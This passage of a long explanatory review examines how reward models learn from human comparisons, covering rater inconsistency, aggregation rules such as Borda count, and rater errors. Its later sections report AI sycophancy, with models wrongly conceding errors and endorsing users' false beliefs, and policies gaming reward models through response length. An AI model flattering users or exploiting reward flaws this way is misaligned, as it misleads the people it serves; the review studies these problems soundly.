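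The distinction between regret and partial return could matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The two give identical predictions if raters compare complete attempts that start from the same point and chance plays no part. But complete attempts may take hours to read, and if developers show raters excerpts instead, they have to decide what the raters are judging. Suppose one excerpt shows a coding agent fixing three small faults, and another shows it spending the same amount of time finding the cause of all three. The first agent has achieved more so far, but the second may have made the better decision. A rater could reasonably choose either, and a reward model that assumes the wrong rule will learn the wrong reward from that choice.

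### Separating goals from beliefs

Judging an excerpt by where it is heading also requires the rater to predict what comes next, and the rater may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid. One clip shows it moving to the left edge, away from the treasure. A person who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will like this clip, because the treasure would then be close. If no such shortcut exists, a learning system that uses the regret rule and is given the true layout will wrongly infer that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge.

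Marklund and Van Roy propose a third rule, called the bootstrapped return:

value of a clip = rewards in the clip + the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come.

The learning system fits both parts to the person's choices but trains the agent only on the first. In chess, for example, a person may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The system can attribute this to a belief that capturing the queen helps win the game, so the agent need not treat capturing queens as a goal. The rule also covers people who choose by partial return, since their estimate of the future is zero everywhere.

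Marklund and Van Roy proved that rewards learned this way match the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that some reward function can represent the goals, and that people prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The result avoids the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised through the second assumption, which allows people to be wrong about the world but not about which imagined future they like better.

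One study tested a method for separating people's goals from their beliefs on two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether a robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a grid of only 25 squares. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the estimates of what would happen next then cancelled out. The study included no human choices, so it is still unknown whether real people's choices separate this neatly into goals and beliefs.

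### Do raters have a preference to report?

All these rules assume that raters already have a view when they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue, and that developers should check it before deciding how to combine raters' answers. They draw on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but answers anyway. The paper also draws on findings in psychology that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever seems relevant at that moment, so the same person may choose A over B and yet give B the higher mark.

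Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. They found pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36 per cent were. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. The two PRISM figures can both be right only if the raters with the most pairs were much more consistent than the others.

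The figure of 36 per cent probably overstates the problem. The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these one request was more harmful than the other, so some difference in score was justified. For the other three pairs, which meant the same thing, 71 per cent of the scores differed by no more than 15 points and 17 per cent differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

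The researchers classified 44 cases from PRISM, in which a person had given different scores to the same response to the same prompt, by the type of inconsistency. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, including a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54 and which could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one seemed to be a real opinion that had not yet settled.

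These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. An unstable score counts as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so unstable scores for greetings were bound to be classified that way.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts verdicts in one direction rather than averaging out.

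Part of this may come from how severe raters use the scale. They give nearly every request a score close to 100, which leaves little room for inconsistency, so a measure of consistency will tend to favour them. Removing inconsistent raters would then mostly remove lenient ones. The reversed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves reward models.

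They also respond to the objection that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate. They argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies, since a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it but rewrite a confusing question. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable. They also address the objection that careless raters cause most of the inconsistency. They report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between raters.

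They answer the objection that repeated questions cost too much by arguing that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. They concede more to the view that existing methods work well enough, agreeing that it is still unclear how common these problems are and how they affect trained models. They also accept that human feedback may matter less as developers rely more on automatic checks, but they expect it to remain important for safety training and evaluation.

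### Repeating a comparison

Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores, but most reward models learn from comparisons. A person can forget how generously they used a scale last week and still know which of two responses is better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people's ratings and rankings of the same pairs of responses sometimes disagreed. In their explanations, people who ranked responses concentrated on the differences between them, such as one sounding "a bit unnatural", which may explain the disagreement.

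*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, includes a small direct test of whether people repeat their judgements. People compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

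This much inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people's choices vary. If someone picks their favoured response with probability p each time, their two answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 per cent. People in this study were therefore about as consistent as someone who picks their favourite four times out of five, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. The same calculation gives a p of 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. Some of the apparent reversals may not have been full reversals, since a person could call the two responses about the same the second time.

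The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, since there were only 75 comparisons. But it is consistent with the choice model's prediction that people are less reliable when two responses are close. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs where one response was much better, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close cases.

### Circular preferences and the order of responses

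Random variation alone would not make people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A over many repetitions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people's choices were transitive once researchers allowed for such variation, including a recent study of moral judgements. This supports only part of what reward models assume. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts how often people will choose A over C, and transitive choices can still fail to match that prediction.

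There are few direct tests on people comparing three or more chatbot responses, although such tests would be inexpensive. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using sets of three texts to check whether a rater is consistent, which takes only one session, unlike repeating questions. According to the paper, the check assumes that the rater's criteria stay fixed. A rater who judges one pair by accuracy and the next by clarity may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without being careless.

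Some developers take circular preferences for granted. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, calls human preferences "often intransitive and context-dependent" and treats the Bradley-Terry model as an approximation. Its procedure looks for groups of labels that contradict one another, then corrects them or gives them less weight. The contradictions arise between labels on similar prompts and responses, so they are not evidence that any single person has circular preferences. Correcting the labels makes the data fit the Bradley-Terry model better whether or not the original labels were mistaken.

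The order in which people see two responses may affect which one they prefer. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference slightly favoured the second response, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could not tell why. The most recently read response may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses.

The order in which people see answers can affect which one they choose. In August 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be weaker when a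 rater sees only two. If developers randomise the order, this bias will not favour either response overall, but it will make raters look less certain than they are and so shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores.

### Comparisons made by language models

Tests of transitivity are much larger for language models, which developers increasingly use as judges. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. They repeated every comparison with four wordings and in both orders. They checked a condition that the Bradley-Terry model implies: if a judge chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

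The models broke this condition by more than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

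Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model behaves like a mixture of several consistent judges, one of which happens to answer each time. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new comparisons better than one with a single ranking. But 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task broke the condition even though the best fit had effectively one ranking, so mixed rankings can't be the whole explanation.

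Other results vary with the model and the task. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 on choice experiments designed for people. The models' choices were generally transitive, and only versions trained for chat or to follow instructions produced violations. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, 4.7 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements were circular, compared with 12.2 per cent of Llama 4's and 15.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5's. Random choices would be circular at least a quarter of the time, so these judges did much better than chance, but they would still give a developer many contradictory labels.

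Wasson and colleagues asked five newer models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of short stories. Across all five models, the choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 cases. Only 8 passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether there was a consistent ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent than they would be in normal use.

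Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of those models, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A reward model trained on AI comparisons also pools many judgements, so it can learn consistent scores even when the judge's individual choices are inconsistent.

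## What does a reward model learn when people disagree with one another?

Two raters who see the same pair of responses often choose differently. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. Developers usually fit one score to all the raters' comparisons, so training has to settle these disagreements.

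### How often raters agree

Agreement was much the same in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. Their contractors agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73 per cent. The researchers also estimated that 73 per cent of the training labels matched what they would have chosen. These figures exclude comparisons where someone had no preference, which probably makes agreement look higher than it was.

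Screening raters carefully may not increase agreement much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Ouyang and colleagues screened their raters, partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. But a second group of raters, who took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time. Agreement was lower in an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where researchers and contractors chose the same text as the best of four roughly 38 to 46 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced 25 per cent agreement.

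Cohen's kappa makes such figures easier to compare by allowing for chance. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If raters choose each of two responses half the time, agreement of 72.6 per cent gives a kappa of 0.45. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Its version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so these two figures are only roughly comparable with the 0.45 for InstructGPT.

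Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 chatbot replies to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) for how far it endorsed the user's view. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), two raters placed 95 political passages on a five-level scale. They chose the same level for 62 per cent of passages and were within one level for 89 per cent, so they mostly disagreed about how strongly a passage leaned, not which way. Narrow criteria can produce much higher agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave AI summaries of court judgments identical marks between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion, but most summaries got high marks, which makes agreement easy.

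### Mistakes, readings and tastes

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority vote of three contractors, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent, as we would expect if individual mistakes partly cancelled out. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent when they discussed them. They may have pointed out things that others had missed or agreed on how to interpret the task, and some may simply have given in.

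Zhang and colleagues studied pairs of responses where raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater felt strongly. These made up 39 per cent of the MultiPref dataset and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing several for each pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 per cent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14 per cent in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

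Unclear prompts accounted for 20 and 22 per cent. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database server). One response described itself as such a server and the other displayed a command prompt. A rater could reasonably think the user wanted either. Other disagreements were about values, such as whether to answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

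Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than error. That seems right for these datasets, but much of the disagreement is about length and layout, which is different from a conflict of moral values. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and their classifications agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6.

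The labels alone cannot distinguish between these causes. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a pair of responses, A and B, on which anonymous raters split 50–50. Every rater may waver between the two, half may always prefer A and half always prefer B, or nobody may have a preference and raters had to pick one because the form required it. All three cases produce the same data, however many raters take part.

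Asking the same person twice helps, because people with settled views repeat their answers. Saravanan and colleagues proved that

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting differences between people. If everyone wavers, both rates are 50 per cent and τ is 0. If the raters form two fixed camps, the rates are 50 per cent and 0, and τ is 1. Raters with no preference also look like waverers when they have to choose, so a developer needs to offer "no preference" as an answer too. The proof assumes that people answer independently each time, whereas real raters may remember what they said. The researchers' simulations also used 512 ordinary labels for every pair, while HelpSteer2 has three to five. In practice, a developer could probably estimate τ for a type of prompt but not for each pair.

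### One score as an election

When a reward model that gives each response a single score is trained on the judgements of people who disagree, it ranks responses by their average win rate against other responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and higher-ranked candidates get more points.

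The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. If every pair appears equally often, the loss is lowest when each response a satisfies

sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum of P(a preferred to b),

where both sums run over all the other responses b. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict and the right side is the actual number, each as a share of the comparisons. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

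Suppose 51 raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 1.51 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | 0 |

Of the 100 raters, 51 think A is the best of the three responses, but B gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to C. The fitted scores imply that raters will choose B over A 67 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 49 per cent. If the starting policy gives all three responses equally often and β is 0.5, the best policy will give B about four times as often as A.

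There is a good case for choosing B. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 people rank A last. A developer who wants one chatbot that nobody much dislikes might well prefer B, and a 51 to 49 majority is a weak reason to give the other 49 their worst option.

The problem is that a third response decides the winner, as in the *Jackpot!* experiment. Without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49. All 100 raters agree that C is worse than B, so including C provides little evidence about whether A or B is better. It is informative only if the 49 raters who ranked C above A did so because they strongly dislike A, but they may have done so because C is almost identical to B.

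Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 48 of the 51 who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.505 and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to organise this, but people might if their feedback trained a chatbot's answers on a political subject.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about strong preferences that few people hold. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which go to low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and each loses 1 point of value when the information is included, while each of the others gains 10. Including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but responses that include it lose 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the policy learns to leave it out.

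If the aim is to maximise average benefit, this is a fault. *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticises standard fitting because it can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way of fitting the scores. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that the scores rank responses by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That might be roughly true of differences in taste about wording, but it is not true of the Pell Grant information, which a minority needs far more than anyone needs the alternative.

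Better fitting cannot fully solve this, because no method can always recover the average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar result, but also shows that a developer who knows which pairs of labels came from the same person can estimate how much people differ and approximately correct for it.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. In real datasets, many prompts have just two responses and one label, so the average win rate is only a guide to what the network will learn.

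### Majority rule and the reply

Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, judge voting rules by conditions a fair rule should meet. Majority consistency requires that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters win. Condorcet consistency requires that a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head win. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever such a ranking exists. The outcome in the example with 51 and 49 raters violates all three, since A should win under each.

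Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that treating disagreement as random error makes little sense when people have different values. In the reward models Micha considers, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, training can even violate Pareto optimality, the condition that a response everyone prefers to another should rank above it. Large networks are more flexible, so this failure may be rarer in practice.

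Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it breaks such basic conditions. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 100 per cent, so a response that won all its comparisons must have the highest average. They prove that under this assumption the fitted scores meet both the Condorcet and pairwise majority conditions.

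The theorem is correct, but it applies to the majority of recorded labels, which may differ from the majority of people. Suppose a developer picks one of the example's 100 raters at random for each pair. A will win both its comparisons only 26 per cent of the time (0.51 × 0.51), B will win both of its comparisons 49 per cent of the time, and the remaining 25 per cent of datasets will be circular. So A, the majority's choice, will usually lose even though the scores reflect the labels. Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's success on these conditions "largely incidental", a result of saving money on labels.

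For datasets with several raters per pair, they propose replacing the individual labels with the majority label before fitting the scores. This ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The change takes almost no extra work, and some developers already train on majority labels. Micha recommends a more elaborate version of this rule, which also satisfies Pareto optimality when the score is a weighted sum of features.

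The drawback of majority labels is that a vote of 51 to 49 looks the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on every label. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the majority-label models gave their preferred response a 79 per cent chance of winning on average, compared with 67 per cent for the models trained on every label. Where most raters called the pair a tie, the figures were 66 and 58 per cent. Majority labels thus made the reward models more confident, even about ties. That may be acceptable if the developer only wants to choose one answer, but it makes majority rule a poor way to find out whether people are divided.

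### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. One version learns an average and a variance for each response from the comparisons. A wide range should mean that people would disagree about the response, and more data of the same kind won't necessarily narrow it.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Combining the two sets of judgements creates disagreement with a source that the researchers know but don't give to the reward model. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table judge a response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of scores.

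| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for a set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

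The best cautious version nearly halved the ordinary reward model's rate but was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. The new reward models did worse than the ordinary one when they used only the average, so the gain came from the caution. The researchers tested only the scores, not a policy trained on them. Such caution also gives a small group of objectors close to a veto, which makes sense for instructions on building a weapon but much less for jokes.

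Zhang and colleagues trained a similar reward model on every rater's label. Standard reward models are bad at recognising disagreement. One trained on majority labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. The new model was better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A developer could use it to find prompts where the chatbot should ask what the user wants.

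### Separate models for different people

The more ambitious remedy is to train a different reward model, or a different policy, for each group of people. This is easy if the developer knows the groups, but often the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that the groups can then be impossible to find. In their proof, half the raters have exactly the opposite values to the other half, so the raters split 50–50 on every pair, whatever those values are.

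Chidambaram and colleagues' solution is to show people three responses and ask for the best. Suppose half of the raters score three responses 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair still splits evenly, but the middle response will be the favourite only 12 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for each of the others. If everyone chose at random, each would be the favourite 33 per cent of the time. The method relies on a theorem from economics that such choices reveal the full distribution of values, provided that scores are a weighted sum of known features and the responses vary enough. Asking each person for many two-way choices would also work, though the number needed grows with the complexity of the reward model.

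They tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice. The table shows how often the best available policy for each personality ranked new pairs correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Groups inferred from two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
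| Groups inferred from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True groups known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposed groups, but by only a fraction of what knowing the groups would have achieved, and the third group did slightly worse than with a single policy. A second test used simulated people who gave the same answers as poll respondents in four countries. Separate policies were more accurate than one shared policy for Britain and Pakistan, but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The method also requires training a policy for each group, and its results depend on how it first sorts people. So far, the theoretical support for the method is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

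Separate policies suit disagreements about length or format, since giving one user short answers doesn't affect anyone else. They help less with the question about disciplining a pet, where people disagree about what the chatbot should tell all users, not just themselves. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can take account of diverse raters and still produce one approved answer where several were acceptable.

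A developer who needs a single policy can still choose a different rule for combining the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest loss that any group suffers relative to its own best policy. This cut the worst group's loss, measured in reward, from 3.18 to 1.73 in the four-country test and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality test. The rule protects minorities that Borda count and majority rule would both override, but it gives a group the same protection whether it contains a third of users or a handful, so the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined.

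## What does a reward model learn when people judge wrongly?

Pooling the judgements of many raters removes mistakes only if different raters make different ones. Suppose each rater picks the better response 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five raters is then right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if something about the responses misleads people, so that each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 32 and about 2 per cent, and adding raters makes the wrong choice look more certain.

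In a simple case from OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot appeared to grasp an object but had only placed its hand between the object and the camera. A second rater would not have helped, because they would have watched the clip from the same angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This fix worked because they had noticed the trick and knew what the raters were missing. With written answers, developers often don't know that raters have been misled or what the raters missed.

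### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied error of this kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

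They then looked for the cause in the raters' comparisons, the reward model and the training of the policy. To study the raters' choices, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices with 71.3 per cent accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

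To test the reward model used to train Claude 2, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096.

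Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of response also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore seem to come from not knowing the answer, a problem that more comparisons from similar people would not fix.

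Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two forms. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues think earlier stages of training probably contribute. They traced the sycophancy partly to raters and partly to the reward model, but did not show that either was the main cause.

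Agreeing with users is appropriate when they are right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, recorded whether the user's claim was valid before asking whether raters favoured agreement. A language model graded the responses in three sets of human comparisons. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority of human graders 92 per cent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

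| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits two of the datasets better than the third, which comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts. In that dataset, the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The researchers suggest that the datasets differ because the raters and their tasks differed. A reward model trained on a dataset in which agreement is mostly deserved could still learn to favour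 agreement for its own sake.

A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer a response that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the scores only 0.2 apart. If the starting policy endorses the belief 20 per cent of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy will endorse it 65 per cent of the time. If the starting policy endorses it only 1 per cent of the time, the rate rises to 7 per cent, so starting with a policy that rarely endorses false beliefs gives some protection.

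*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses this mechanism and tests it on public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, the researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made the chosen responses more sycophantic, and on the others it made them less so. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the score when a response endorses a false belief. The penalty needs a reliable detector of such responses, and the policy might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

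The most direct evidence that users favour sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. For example, on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The human figure was zero because the posts were selected by that judgement.

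In three experiments, 2,405 people read or discussed advice about a personal conflict. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated sycophantic responses about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again.

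Cheng and colleagues did not trace the models' behaviour back through training, so the 49 per cent figure applies only to the final policies. The participants' ratings show that training a reward model on such feedback could lead it to favour sycophancy, a risk that became public when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Paid raters who judge other people's conversations may be less susceptible to flattery, because they are not the ones being told that they behaved well.

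### Length and confidence

Raters favoured longer responses in the summarisation experiments, but it is harder to attribute the length of policies' responses to raters alone. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on three datasets: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and artificial labels for conversations (RLCD). The policies wrote longer responses in every case. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

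They also trained policies without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. The table gives each policy's win rate against the supervised model it started from.

| Training or selection | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

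The judges were language models simulating human judges, and they may have favoured length. Such a preference cannot fully explain the results, because on WebGPT and RLCD, responses chosen as the longest of eight were longer than those from the length-trained policy but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its responses with repetition, so the responses became more descriptive instead.

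They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. Longer responses won the comparisons only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length. No person had labelled the RLCD data, so human taste cannot directly explain the bias there. Balancing the WebGPT data for length removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. Apparently the reward model had learned little from those comparisons besides length.

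In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave responses an overall mark and another group checked them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall mark most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they may matter more to the user.

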